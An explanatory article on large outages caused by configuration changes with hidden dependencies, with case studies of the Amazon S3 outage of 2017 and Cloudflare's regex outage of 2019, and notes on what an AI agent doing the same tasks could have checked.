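# Configuration changes that caused large outages through dependencies their operators did not see

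## How a small change can stop a large system

An outage is a period when a computing service stops working for its users. Storms and broken hardware cause some outages, but many begin with a deliberate change by the operator, the company or team that runs the system. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running reliable services, most incidents at Google start when engineers release a new version of a program or new settings.

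In several of the largest outages between 2017 and 2026, an operator made a routine change without knowing that something else depended on what was changed, or the change triggered an unnoticed fault in running software. A maintenance command cut Facebook off from the internet in 2021, and an update to a CrowdStrike security product crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024. Engineers speak of a hidden dependency when one system relies on another, or on an unstated assumption, and the people making a change do not know of it or do not think of it. Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from post-mortems, reports on what happened and why that operators usually write themselves.

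### Why settings travel faster than code

Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* divides a computing system into the software, the data it works on, and the configuration, which people use to change how the system behaves. Configuration includes the number of servers to run, for example, or a rule that blocks visitors from a certain address. These categories overlap, since settings files and databases sometimes contain small programs. A configuration push sends new settings, rules or data to running systems without releasing new program code.

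Engineers introduce new code slowly, with review by colleagues, tests and small increments. Changing a single setting can alter a system just as drastically. For example, one bad rule in a firewall, the filter that decides which network connections a machine accepts, can lock engineers out of the machine they are configuring. Yet Google notes that settings often exist in an environment that is untested or even untestable.

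A new setting can reach servers much faster than new software does. Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies, described its practice in *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published after two outages. The company released new software first to its employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and the system automatically undid the release if something looked wrong. A new setting reached 90% of its servers within seconds, without these safeguards. At Meta, which owns Facebook, engineers can see a new setting take effect across more than a million servers within seconds, according to Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*.

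Companies have good reasons to want this speed. A rule that blocks an attack is of little use if it arrives after the attacker, and Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius* compares a delayed security setting to a front door that locks 20 minutes after the owner has left. Routing weights, which divide traffic among servers, have to change as traffic changes, or some servers will overload. A quota, which caps how much of a service one customer may use, protects other customers from a flood of requests only if it takes effect during the flood. During an incident, a setting is often the quickest thing an engineer can change.

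Operators differ on how often configuration changes need to take effect quickly. After its two outages, Cloudflare judged that near-instant changes were often useful but rarely necessary, and promised to release every configuration change gradually. Meta never expects to put all of its changes through its slower test, because many of them cannot wait ten minutes. When Cloudflare reported in 2026 that its programme was complete, it said it released changes gradually "in most cases", which is closer to Meta's position than its original promise was.

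The number of configuration changes adds to the difficulty. Meta makes more than 100,000 a day, many of them through automation. An operator might give such work to an agent, an AI system that is usually built on a language model and carries out tasks by running commands and using tools, because there are more changes than engineers can review and the changes often cannot wait. Cloudflare already uses agents to enforce its engineering rules, from design review through deployment to incident analysis.

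### The usual safeguards

Before a change takes effect, an automatic test, validator or audit tool normally has to approve it. The simplest of these pre-change checks look for errors of form, such as a missing bracket. Better ones look for settings that make no sense. Google gives the examples of a setting that points to a directory that does not exist, and one that requests a thousand times more memory than the machine has because its author had a different unit in mind. Such checks cover only the mistakes their programmers thought of, and they can themselves have bugs. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that a bug kept Facebook's audit tool from stopping the command that caused its 2021 outage.

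A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the system, checks the result, and then extends the change step by step. The first group of machines or users to receive it is called the canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas. In an example from Google, a faulty release makes 20% of requests fail, but the canary handles only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail while engineers discover the problem.

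A canary can be as large as a whole data-centre region. Meta runs more than 20 regions and can lose any one of them without its users noticing, so it tries a new setting on one region, picked at random, for about ten minutes. Automatic monitoring compares that region with the others on crashes, errors, revenue and user activity. In one case an engineer had set a timeout (the time a program waits for an answer before giving up) too low. Logins broke throughout the test region, and the system stopped the change before it reached the other regions.

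The test region in that story shows what engineers mean by blast radius, which is how much of a system a single change or failure can affect. Geography is one way to measure it, but a change limited to one city can still stop everything there. Cloudflare also counts the kinds of customer affected and the number of separate products a failure spreads to, because a fault in its bot detection had brought down the unrelated control panel that customers log in to.

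Canaries still miss some faults. A fault that appears only under heavy load will probably not show at a quiet hour, and a canary reveals problems only in what operators measure. Watching more services helps, but each added check sometimes raises a false alarm. Meta illustrates this with hypothetical figures in which a harmless change passes three checks 86% of the time and six checks only 23% of the time. Removing the least reliable of the six raises the figure to 76%, but leaves that service unwatched. Cost and old software also limit coverage. At the start of 2024, only about 5% of Meta's configuration changes went through the regional test, and some months later the share was just over 15%.

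If a bad change still gets through, the operator can try to roll the system back to its state before the change. Google prefers this to a hurried repair because operators can be more confident in a state that recently worked than in a new patch. But rollback only works if somebody can still reach the system. When a user picks a new screen resolution, desktop computers restore the old setting unless the user confirms the new one within a few seconds, because the user could not undo the choice on an unreadable screen. Google recommends the same automatic return, or at least an automatic halt, for any change that might make operators lose control of the system.

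The control plane is the part of a system that configures and manages it, and the data plane is the part that does the work for users. *Control planes and data planes*, a document from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives the example of a rented server, which the control plane starts and which belongs to the data plane once it is running. Control planes have more moving parts than data planes and fail more often. Amazon therefore designs its data planes to keep working with what they already have when the control plane goes down, as AWS's *Static stability* explains. That design gives less protection against a bad configuration push, because the control plane is still working and delivers the harmful value to the data plane.

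### How a healthy server becomes unreachable

DNS (the Domain Name System) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers on the internet use to find one another. A browser sends the name to a resolver, a server that the user's internet provider usually runs. As Cloudflare's *DNS server types* describes, the resolver answers from a stored copy if it has one, and otherwise queries a chain of servers that ends at the authoritative server, which holds the official record for that name. If the authoritative server does not reply and the stored copy has expired, the browser gets an error, even if the website's own machines are working.

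Traffic can reach an internet address only if routers have a route to it. The internet consists of many separate networks, which use BGP (the Border Gateway Protocol) to exchange information about which addresses can be reached through them. *RFC 4271* (Rekhter et al., 2006), which defines the protocol's current version, describes this exchange of "reachability information" as its primary function. A network advertises ranges of addresses to its neighbours, which pass the advertisements on. When it withdraws an advertisement, routers elsewhere drop the route and can no longer deliver traffic to those addresses.

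Facebook had built its DNS servers to withdraw their own BGP advertisements whenever they could not reach its data centres. This makes sense if one location has a bad connection and others can take over. But in the October 2021 outage, the whole internal network went down, so every location withdrew its advertisements at once. The servers "became unreachable even though they were still operational" (Facebook, 2021).

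These failures also generate extra traffic, because apps retry after an error and people reload the page or restart the app. In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx estimated that DNS resolvers worldwide were handling 30 times more queries than usual on the day of the Facebook outage. A retry surge occurs when such repeated requests or restarts overload a system as it recovers.

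### An invented example: the shop that could not log in

Suppose the delivery team at an online shop keeps a settings file with one line for each country the shop ships to, giving the postage and the telephone prefix that couriers need. Three years ago, a programmer on another team was writing the login service, which checks customers' passwords and texts them a confirmation code. The programmer needed a list of telephone prefixes, so they had the login service read this file. They have since left the shop.

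The delivery team adds six countries to its list, bringing the total from 47 to 53. The pre-change check confirms every line is complete and every country exists. The team then tries the new file on one of its twelve delivery servers for ten minutes. The server calculates postage correctly and errors don't increase, so the team pushes the file to every machine that holds a copy.

The login servers read the file a few seconds later. The login program sets aside room for 50 countries, which seemed like plenty when the shop shipped to nine. At line 51 it reaches a case its programmer never handled and crashes. The server restarts the program, which reads the same file and crashes again. Customers who had already signed in can go on shopping, so sales fall slowly, and the first alarm shows only a rise in failed logins.

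The login team checks its own recent changes and finds none from the past two weeks. Forty minutes later, an engineer notices the name of the delivery file in a crash record and calls the delivery team, which agrees at once to roll back. Rolling back takes one click in the shop's publishing tool, but staff sign in to that tool through the login service, which is down. The shop's emergency password is in the company's password store, behind the same sign-in page. Meanwhile, thousands of customers keep pressing the login button, enough to overload the first server that comes back.

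### Four things that can stay hidden

The shop's engineers were missing four different pieces of knowledge, and no single safeguard would have supplied them all.

A change can break another system that uses the part being changed. The delivery team did not know that the login service read its file, so it included no login servers among its canaries. Meta had the same problem on a large scale. It first asked the owners of each service to list the settings their service used, but the lists were incomplete and soon out of date. Services often use shared libraries, ready-made pieces of code that read settings the service's owners have never looked at. Meta replaced the lists with automatic tracking of which services read which settings, and now uses that record to choose where to test a change. A similar record would have shown the delivery team that the login service read its file.

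A small change can trigger a latent fault in the program that reads the new data, meaning a defect that does nothing until particular data or load reaches it. The login program had always been liable to crash on long lists, but it had never received one. Even if the delivery team had known that the login service read the file, someone would have had to read the code or test it with the new file to find the fault. Cloudflare traced both of its late-2025 outages to programs that assumed their input would always be valid. Its remedy is to make programs reject data they cannot read and keep using the last version that worked, which would have kept the shop running too. The company also believes that its new coding rules would have caught both faults in review if it had enforced them earlier. That is plausible, but the rules came after the outages, when everyone knew which mistakes to forbid.

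A small change can stop a large system by breaking a limit or assumption that nobody wrote down. The login program had a limit of 50 lines, which appeared in no document that the delivery team could have consulted. A limit is not necessarily a defect. Even if the program had rejected line 51 and kept running, customers in the last three countries would have received no confirmation codes. A pre-change check could have counted the lines, but only if someone had told its programmers about the limit. Cloudflare found that many such limits and assumptions had been known only to senior engineers or discovered only after an incident. It now collects them in written rules that every team must follow.

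A configuration change can block its own repair when the recovery tools run on the system being changed. The publishing tool and the rollback may both work, but operators can't use them if they can't sign in. Engineers call this a circular dependency. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a failure across its network can block access to the tools needed to repair it. The same kind of dependency affected some of its customers in November 2025, when those who were not already signed in could not reach their control panel because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had also failed.

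The remedy is emergency access, a separate route into a system for when the normal login or network is down. It takes upkeep, and the shop's password store shows how easily a separate route can turn out to depend on the same thing as the main one. Cloudflare had emergency routes before its outages, but only a handful of people could use them, and they gave access to few tools. It has since built backup ways to sign in to 18 key services, and in April 2026 it had more than 200 people practise using its emergency routes.

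## Amazon S3, February 2017: one wrong input removed servers that other services needed

Amazon S3 (Simple Storage Service) stores files, such as photographs and backups, for other companies' websites and apps, which fetch them over the internet when needed. Customers choose a region, a group of data centres in one part of the world, to hold their files. On 28 February 2017, a maintenance command stopped S3 in the Northern Virginia region for almost three hours, and full recovery took more than four.

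The outage occurred in Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1), AWS's oldest region. In 2017 the region hosted 84 of AWS's 86 services, more than any other, according to the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Lights out at Amazon* (2017). Many of those services kept their own data in S3.

### The command

That morning, the S3 team was trying to find out why its billing system was running slowly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), at 9:37 am Pacific time an authorised team member following an established playbook (a written procedure for a recurring task) ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing uses. The employee entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed a larger set of servers, which supported two other subsystems.

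AWS designs S3 so that losing significant capacity has little or no effect on customers, and its engineers had routinely removed and replaced servers since S3 launched in 2006. This time the command removed too much capacity from two subsystems that S3 needed to run.

The index subsystem records the location and metadata, such as the name, of every object in the region. S3 needs it for all four basic requests: GET (fetch an object), LIST (show which objects exist), PUT (store a new one) and DELETE. The placement subsystem allocates storage for new objects, so only PUT uses it, but it also needs the index to work properly. AWS did not report any damage to the stored files, but S3 could not locate them without the index.

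### Why the restart took until 1:54 pm

Both subsystems lost so much capacity that AWS had to restart them completely. AWS did not explain why returning the missing servers would not have been enough.

AWS had to restore the index first because placement depends on it. By 12:26 pm, enough of the index was running for customers to fetch, list and delete objects again, and it fully recovered at 1:18 pm. Customers could not store new objects normally until placement recovered at 1:54 pm. ThousandEyes (2017), a network monitoring company, measured S3 from outside and found it completely down from 9:40 am to 12:36 pm, which matches AWS's account to within about ten minutes.

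Checking that the metadata was intact took part of the time. AWS had a strong reason not to skip this step, because a damaged index could leave S3 unable to find objects it still held. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Tom Killalea in an interview that S3 puts durability, meaning never losing an object, before everything else, including availability.

AWS said the restart and these checks took longer than it expected. It had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. AWS reported that S3 held 40 billion objects at the end of 2008 and more than 2 trillion by April 2013, almost four years before the outage.

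An earlier outage had been a clear sign that a restart time measured at one size would not hold at another. In July 2008, corrupted messages spread among S3's servers, and AWS shut down all the components that processed requests, then restarted them in the United States and Europe at the same time. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008), Europe began serving customers again at 2:57 pm and the United States at 4:02 pm, because Europe had fewer servers. AWS then changed S3 to make such restarts much faster. The 2008 restart involved different parts of S3, so its length could not have predicted how long the index would take to restart in 2017.

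An untested restart time is a hidden property of a system. Unlike the 50-line limit in the invented shop, it can't be found by reading the code, because it depends on the amount of data, the number of servers and how they compete for resources as they start. Any measurement becomes outdated as the system grows.

Operators who know that a restart will be slow can plan for it, even if they can't make it fast. In November 2020, Kinesis, an AWS service that handles streams of data, failed in the same region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) reports that the team knew a full restart of the service's many thousands of front-end servers would take a long time. The team could bring back only a few hundred an hour, because servers that started too quickly would have too few resources left to answer requests. A wrong guess about the cause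 would have doubled the recovery time, so the team waited to confirm the cause before restarting. While it investigated, it also prepared a configuration change to speed up the restart. Kinesis still took about twelve hours to return to normal after the first servers came back.

### The services that depended on S3

While S3 was down, AWS customers could not reliably launch new servers on EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. AWS did not list machines that were already running as affected, which fits its practice of keeping running resources (the data plane) independent of the systems that create and change them (the control plane). EBS, which provides virtual disks for those machines, had trouble when a disk needed data from a snapshot, a backup copy held in S3. The failure also affected Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, and the web console for managing S3.

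Other services had the same dependency. ThousandEyes found that load balancers (which spread traffic among servers), the Redshift data warehouse and a database service barely worked or did not work at all. The failure also affected companies with no obvious connection to file storage, such as Slack, Trello, Quora and Medium. Down Detector, a site where people check whether other sites are down, also had problems.

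Not everyone recovered immediately after S3 returned at 1:54 pm, because some AWS services had accumulated a backlog of work. CRN's *AWS Apologizes For Cloud Outage, Blames Typo* reported that customers' automated programs also caused a surge of retries by all trying to resume their uploads and downloads at once.

The outage also prevented AWS staff from changing the status of individual services on its public status page, the Service Health Dashboard, until 11:37 am, because the administration console they used relied on S3. AWS instead posted updates on Twitter and in a banner across the top of the page. In *Amazon S3 down* (2017), a thread on an outages mailing list, one subscriber reported that the page still showed S3 in green. The Cambridge researchers note that the page stopped updating for users in every region, although only the Virginia region's storage had failed. Unlike Facebook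 in 2021, AWS does not appear to have lost the tools it needed for the repair.

After the outage, AWS changed the console for updating its status page to run across several regions. This dealt with the dependency on S3 in Virginia, but during the Kinesis failure in 2020, AWS again could not update the page in the usual way, because the tool for posting updates used Cognito, a login service that used Kinesis. By then AWS had a backup tool with very few dependencies, and it worked. But posting was still slow, because the support staff were less familiar with it and had to do more by hand. AWS then added the backup tool to their regular training.

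### Which fixes would have stopped the outage

AWS announced its explanation and fixes two days after the outage. The most important fix was a capacity floor, a check that blocks any server removal that would take a subsystem below the minimum capacity it needs. The floor would have stopped this outage, provided AWS had set each subsystem's minimum correctly. It checks what a command would do, so it works even if nobody notices that an input is wrong.

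AWS also made the tool remove servers more slowly. This would probably have helped, but only if an engineer or an automatic monitor had noticed falling capacity in time to stop the command. AWS did not publish the old or new speed, so outsiders can't judge how much more time the change would have given them. AWS also began auditing its other tools for similar checks, which could prevent the same mistake elsewhere.

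Splitting the index into smaller partitions, which AWS calls cells, would mainly have shortened the outage. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to a ship's watertight compartments, which keep a hole in the hull from flooding the whole ship. If all the missing index servers had belonged to a few cells, customers in the other cells might have noticed nothing. If the command had removed servers from every cell, the whole region would still have stopped. Either way, engineers could have restarted each cell faster and better predicted how long that would take.

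Cells also help operators keep their knowledge of restart times current. Operators can set a maximum size for a cell, test a restart at that size, and add more cells as the service grows. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* describes this as scaling out instead of scaling up. AWS says S3 now holds more than 500 trillion objects, so engineers today would learn very little from a restart time measured on the single large index of 2017.

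The S3 team had planned to divide the index further later in 2017, but began right after the outage. Such work is slow. By November 2020, AWS had divided the Kinesis servers that process data into cells, but had not finished dividing the front-end servers that direct requests to them. Kinesis had an outage that month after AWS added a relatively small number of servers, which pushed every front-end server over an operating system limit on threads, the separate strands of work a computer runs at once. A check on minimum capacity would not have blocked this, because the change added capacity.

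### Was it a typing mistake?

Most press reports blamed the outage on a typo. Larson's *Amazon Broke The Internet With A Typo* gave this explanation, and CRN's headline attributed the word to AWS. But AWS wrote only that "one of the inputs to the command was entered incorrectly". The employee may have mistyped a number, pasted the wrong value or chosen the wrong group of servers. Softpedia's *Human error can sometimes cause a domino effect* (2017) reported that the employee had entered a number much larger than intended, a detail AWS never gave.

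The mistake mattered, as the popular description says. As far as AWS's account shows, the command would have been harmless with the correct input. Many other outages are caused by changes that operators made exactly as intended, but this employee did not mean to remove the servers that other services needed.

The wrong input explains why the outage began at 9:37 that morning, but not why the tool accepted the command or why S3 needed more than four hours to recover. A capacity floor would have made the tool return an error message instead. Without one, a different slip or an error in the playbook itself could have done the same harm on another day. Calling the event a typo also wrongly suggests that the remedy is for employees to type more carefully. ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage* (2017) comes closer by naming both the mistake and the size of the system.

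### What an agent with the same playbook could have learned

An agent with the employee's task and permissions would have had little reason for suspicion, because it would have been following an approved playbook and using a command that engineers had used safely for years. To avoid the outage, it would have had to check, before running the command, which servers it would remove.

The agent could probably have found out which subsystems used those servers. S3's operators needed some record of this to run the system, although AWS has not described what the employee could see. The agent could also have compared the number of servers on the list with the "small number" that the task called for. A mismatch would have been enough reason to stop, even if the agent did not know about the index.

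The minimum capacity of each subsystem was probably available too. AWS had added these minimums to its tool as limits by the time it published its explanation two days later, which suggests that its engineers already knew them or could work them out quickly. It is less certain that the information was somewhere an agent would look. S3 grew from 8 internal services in 2006 to 262 in 2019, and Killalea remarked that such growth makes it harder for any one engineer to keep an accurate picture of the whole. Written records don't fully solve this. Vogels described people at Amazon who read about an old programming interface on an internal wiki and began sending requests to it, not realising that it was out of date. An agent relying on that wiki could do the same.

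The employee could also have made these checks, which required no unusual skill. An agent may be able to repeat them before every removal with little effort, while a person who has done the job many times without trouble is likely to stop checking. But the agent would need access to the records and a reason to consult them. A minimum capacity enforced by the tool protects against careless agents as well as careless employees.

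There was no record of how long the index would take to restart at its 2017 size. An agent with access to the maintenance history could have learned that nobody had fully restarted the index in a large region for years, so AWS had no recent evidence of how long recovery would take. That would have been a good reason to remove a few servers at a time, but the agent could not have estimated the delay with any confidence. It also could not have safely timed a restart, because restarting the index would have cut off access to every customer's files in the region.

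## Cloudflare, July 2019: a text-matching rule used up every processor

The change that caused a worldwide outage at Cloudflare on 2 July 2019 was the one its engineers intended to make, unlike the wrong input at S3. They added a rule to a security filter and ran it in a test mode that could not block traffic. The rule used so much processor time that most visitors to websites behind Cloudflare got an error page for 27 minutes.

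*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) gives the fullest account of what happened. Graham-Cumming was Cloudflare's chief technology officer and had written the original version of the filter.

### What the filter does

A web application firewall (WAF) examines requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Cloudflare can run one for its customers because it already carries their traffic. In Cloudflare TV's *Security Week Product Discussion*, a member of the firewall team described the simplest WAFs as sets of rules that run against traffic.

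Many rules contain a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of texts. A sample rule in Cloudflare's *Making the WAF 40% faster* (2020) searches a request for an invisible character followed by the word "evil". The rule that caused the outage was meant to catch cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in other people's browsers.

Graham-Cumming and Bluehs (2021) explained in *Story Time* that a firewall stops checking a request once it matches an early rule, but has to check a harmless request against nearly all the rules. Most requests are harmless, so one slow rule can add processing time to almost every request.

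Cloudflare's team maintained 3,868 of these rules. In the 60 days before Graham-Cumming's report, it handled 476 change requests, about one every three hours.

### The 27 minutes

After review, an engineer merged the new rule into the firewall's rule set at 13:31 UTC. At 13:37 an automatic system built the rules and ran the tests, which passed. At 13:42 the same system began sending the new rule to Cloudflare's servers around the world.

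The first alarm came three minutes later, when a test that checks the firewall from outside the company failed. Alarms about falling traffic, error pages and overloaded processors in cities worldwide quickly followed. The processors that handled web traffic were running at nearly 100%, so they could not keep up with requests. Cloudflare's front-line servers still had some capacity and returned "502 Bad Gateway" errors. Traffic fell by as much as 82%, according to the notice that Cloudflare (2019) published the same day. The Register (2019) reported that the outage also stopped Cloudflare's encrypted DNS service.

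Engineers first suspected a new kind of attack. By 14:00 they had ruled that out and identified the firewall as the cause, using live processor data from one machine, a trace of what its programs were doing, and error logs. At 14:02 someone proposed a "global terminate", a switch that disables one component on every server. An engineer used it on the firewall at 14:07, and by 14:09 traffic and processor use were back to normal.

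Cloudflare's other protections kept working, but its customers had no managed firewall rules until 14:52. In the meantime, engineers moved paying customers' traffic away from one city and checked there that the new rule had caused the problem and that removing it fixed it.

### Why the pattern took so long to match

The full rule is long, but Graham-Cumming reduced the harmful part to `.*.*=.*`. A dot stands for any single character, and an asterisk means any number of the preceding item, including none, so the pattern matches any text, followed by any text, an equals sign, and any text again. The second `.*` is unnecessary because `.*=.*` matches the same texts.

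Cloudflare's firewall matched patterns with PCRE, a widely used software library that works by backtracking. It gives the first `.*` as much text as possible, then moves on to the rest of the pattern. If the rest does not fit, it goes back, gives the most recent `.*` one character fewer, and tries again. For the three-character text "x=x", it makes these attempts to find the equals sign:

| Attempt | First `.*` takes | Second `.*` takes | Next character | Equals sign found? |
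|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x=x | nothing | none left | no |
| 2 | x= | x | none left | no |
| 3 | x= | nothing | x | no |
| 4 | x | =x | none left | no |
| 5 | x | = | x | no |
| 6 | x | nothing | = | yes |

The last `.*` then takes the final x. Each attempt involves several smaller operations. Graham-Cumming used a tool that displays each step and counted 23 in all.

The program takes 33 steps when the text has two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three and 555 with twenty. These counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of those x's, so a thousand x's would take about a million steps. The work grows with the square of the length because the program tries almost every way of dividing the text between the first two wildcards. It makes 6 attempts for "x=x" and 253 for the text with twenty x's.

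A text without an equals sign takes more steps, because every attempt fails. Given a text of twenty x's, the program tries all 231 ways of dividing it, then starts again from the second x, then from the third, and so on to the end. The program took 4,067 steps to reject the text, by Graham-Cumming's count.

Cloudflare's 2020 article called the growth exponential, meaning that each extra character multiplies the work, but the step counts for the simplified pattern grow more slowly than that. Cox (2007), in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast*, tested a pattern made of optional letters, where each added letter doubles the number of possibilities. Perl, which also uses backtracking, needed more than sixty seconds to match a text of 29 characters. Cloudflare's full rule had other repeating parts, so it may have been slower than the simplified pattern. Even growth with the square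 of the length is dangerous when requests can be thousands of characters long and the rule runs on servers that handle traffic for a large part of the web.

### A method from 1968 that avoids the growth

More than fifty years before the outage, Thompson's *Regular Expression Search Algorithm* described a way to match patterns in a single pass through the text. The program reads from left to right and keeps a list of all the places in the pattern that it could have reached.

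For `.*.*=.*` and the text "x=x", the list starts with the first and second wildcards. After the first x, the program could still be in either of them. The equals sign could belong to either wildcard, or it could match the equals sign in the pattern, which adds the third wildcard to the list. The program has now found a match, because the third wildcard can be empty, and it does not need to read the final x. If the text is twenty x's, the list stays the same throughout, so each extra x adds the same small amount of work.

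Backtracking is slow because it tries each division of the text separately, even when several divisions lead to the same place in the pattern. Thompson's method lists only the places reached, without recording the routes to them. Cox points out that a pattern with n places can have 2ⁿ routes through it, but the list never holds more than n places.

This advantage depends on keeping duplicates off the list, which Thompson discussed in his closing notes. The pattern `a*a*a*a*a*a*` means the same as `a*`, much as Cloudflare's doubled wildcard means the same as a single one. Thompson found that such a pattern made his list "explode" after only a few letters, because it filled up with duplicates. He fixed this by checking whether a place was already on the list before adding it, which limits the list to the length of the pattern.

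Programmers could already get this protection from RE2, a free library based on the same approach, which Cox released in 2010 (*Regular Expression Article #3*), nine years before the outage. Cloudflare used PCRE because its firewall followed the rule format of ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall that came with PCRE. The format let Cloudflare import rules that others had written, but using PCRE meant that anyone who wrote a rule also had to judge how much work it would cause. *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), a post about the outage on the blog Surfing Complexity, observes that most programmers probably don't know how these libraries work inside.

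### Simulation still used processors

Cloudflare deployed the rule in "simulate" mode, in which a rule examines real traffic and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. The team used this mode to measure how often a rule missed attacks or flagged harmless requests. The rule still had to run on customers' requests, and it ran on the same machines that served those customers.

The mode protected customers only from rules that block the wrong requests, not from rules that use too much processor time. Surfing Complexity makes the general point that a simulation in the live system is itself a change to that system, and that its realism makes it both useful and risky. Testing on separate machines with a copy of the traffic would have been safer but would probably have required much more equipment.

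Cloudflare kept the practice, and Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists emergency rules that it sent out in "log" mode in November 2026. Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026) describes a newer system in which the servers can examine a request after sending it on to the customer's website, unless the customer has set up a rule to block such requests. A slow check then doesn't delay the visitor, but it still uses processor time.

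### A missing guard and tests that measured something else

A few weeks before the outage, Cloudflare reorganised the firewall's code to make it use less processor time, and mistakenly removed a guard that would have helped stop a regular expression from using too much. Graham-Cumming did not explain how the guard had worked or how the mistake happened.

The rules had a hidden dependency on the guard in the code that ran them. The people who wrote rules relied on it, whether or not they knew it existed, and the people who reorganised the code removed it without realising. Nothing happened at first, because the rules already in use didn't need the guard often enough for anyone to notice. Surfing Complexity suggests that one possible reason no rule had caused such an outage before is that the guard had still been in place. That seems likely, since Cloudflare released dozens of new rules every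 week and had gone six years without a global outage.

The automatic tests could not have revealed the loss, because they checked only whether the rules matched the right requests. They sent the firewall a huge collection of requests, some that it should block and some that it should let through. The new rule passed, and Cloudflare later found in the logs that the tests had taken no longer than usual.

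Cloudflare promised to measure each rule's performance during testing. This would catch a slow rule whose extra time gets lost in the total for the whole collection. It might not catch a rule that is slow only on texts longer than any in the collection, because the time backtracking takes depends on both the text and the pattern. To catch such a rule, the tests would also need long requests that almost match.

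### Two seconds to reach every machine

In 2019 Cloudflare already released new software in stages over hours or days. Each release went first to Cloudflare's own employees, then to a location called PIG, for "guinea pig", which served some non-paying customers, then to three canary locations with both paying and non-paying customers, and finally to the rest of the world.

Firewall rules skipped all these stages. They travelled through Quicksilver, Cloudflare's system for distributing settings, which delivered 99% of changes to every machine in more than 180 cities within 2.29 seconds. This speed had let Cloudflare protect customers from a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software in May 2019, shortly before attacks on it surged. But the July rule was a routine improvement, and the written procedure still allowed the team to send it everywhere at once.

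A staged rollout would probably have stopped this outage, even though nobody knew about the missing guard or the slow pattern. The rule exhausted processors worldwide within minutes on ordinary traffic, so the problem would have appeared at the first location with a reasonable mix of customers.

Surfing Complexity notes that Cloudflare can send fewer rules everywhere at once, but can't stop doing so entirely because it needs a fast route for emergencies. A rule written in a hurry during an attack is also more likely to contain a mistake.

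### Locked out by their own product

The engineers agreed on the global terminate at 14:02 but took five more minutes to carry it out. They relied on Cloudflare's own login product, Access, to sign in to the internal control panel, and Access was down too. They also could not reach the systems for tracking changes and building software. They got in through a bypass that they rarely used.

Some staff had also lost their permissions because a security feature disabled the credentials of anyone who did not use the control panel often. This is sensible protection against stolen or forgotten accounts, but people who rarely need the control panel may need it urgently during an outage.

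Even perfect emergency access would have shortened the 27-minute outage by a few minutes at most, because the engineers took 18 minutes from the start of the deployment to identify the firewall as the cause.

### Eleven causes and the promised fixes

Graham-Cumming warned that looking for a single root cause "may obscure the reality" and listed eleven causes. He also announced fixes, which matched some causes better than others.

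| Cause | Announced fix |
|---|---|
| An engineer wrote a pattern that could backtrack enormously | Inspect all 3,868 rules by hand (complete when he wrote) |
| Cloudflare had removed the processor guard by mistake | Restore it (done when he wrote) |
| The matching library did not guarantee a limit on the work | Switch to RE2 or a similar library by 31 July |
| The tests could not detect excessive processor use | Measure the performance of every rule by 19 July |
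| The procedure let a non-urgent rule go everywhere at once | Release rules in stages, except during active attacks |
| The rollback plan meant running the complete build twice | None listed |
| The first alarm about the drop in traffic came too late | None listed |
| Staff updated the public status page too slowly | Update it automatically |
| Staff struggled to reach their own systems and had little practice with the bypass | None listed, though he mentioned the need to practise |
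| Some engineers' credentials had expired | None listed |
| Customers could not reach their control panel or programming interface | Build an emergency way to take both off Cloudflare's network |

Cloudflare's listed fixes thoroughly address the first five causes, which explain why the outage began and spread everywhere. The other six causes made the outage longer or harder to manage, and the list has no specific fix for four of them. Cloudflare may have dealt with those four without saying so, but the login problem returned in its later outages.

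The new library was the strongest fix, because it does not depend on anyone noticing a bad pattern. In July 2019, Cloudflare switched to one inspired by RE2, which guarantees that the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The first version used an amount of memory that Cloudflare called "staggering", so the engineers wrote a shared cache to reduce it. Cloudflare reported no measurable difference in processor use, although Bluehs, who managed the firewall team, called the new library a little slower and more demanding. The slowest requests became faster, as the engineers had expected. Cloudflare later also rewrote the firewall's own code in the programming language Rust.

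Graham-Cumming wrote that he believed "such an outage will never recur", which is a reasonable claim about regular expressions. Bluehs made the narrower claim that the new library prevents "the exact same kind of failure". Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages, but many other settings still reached the whole network within seconds, including those that led to its outages in late 2025.

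### What an agent would have seen

An agent asked to publish this rule would have found everything in order. The change had approval and the tests had passed. The written procedure included release and rollback plans and specifically allowed a worldwide release. The rule would run in a mode that blocked nothing, and hundreds of similar changes had gone out without trouble. Graham-Cumming wrote that everything up to the release had been done "correctly" (his quotation marks).

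The main warning was the two wildcards in a row in the rule's text, which an agent could have noticed by reading it closely. Cox's article had explained the danger of backtracking twelve years earlier. The agent could then have run the pattern on longer and longer texts on a spare machine and watched the time increase, which would have taken minutes and required no special access. The restart time of the S3 index was much harder to find out.

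But the agent would have needed a reason to think about speed. The tests and the simulation both checked whether the rule matched the right requests, and a worldwide release was normal under the procedure. Human reviewers saw the same text and approved it. Even an agent that noticed the pattern might have decided that the processor guard would contain it, unless it checked that the guard was still in the current code.

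The agent could also have asked what "simulate" does to the machines it runs on, which anyone who knew how the firewall worked could have answered. Finding a slower way to release the rule would have been harder. In Surfing Complexity's interpretation, the firewall had no way to release a rule in stages, so the agent could only have refused to publish it or asked a person to decide.

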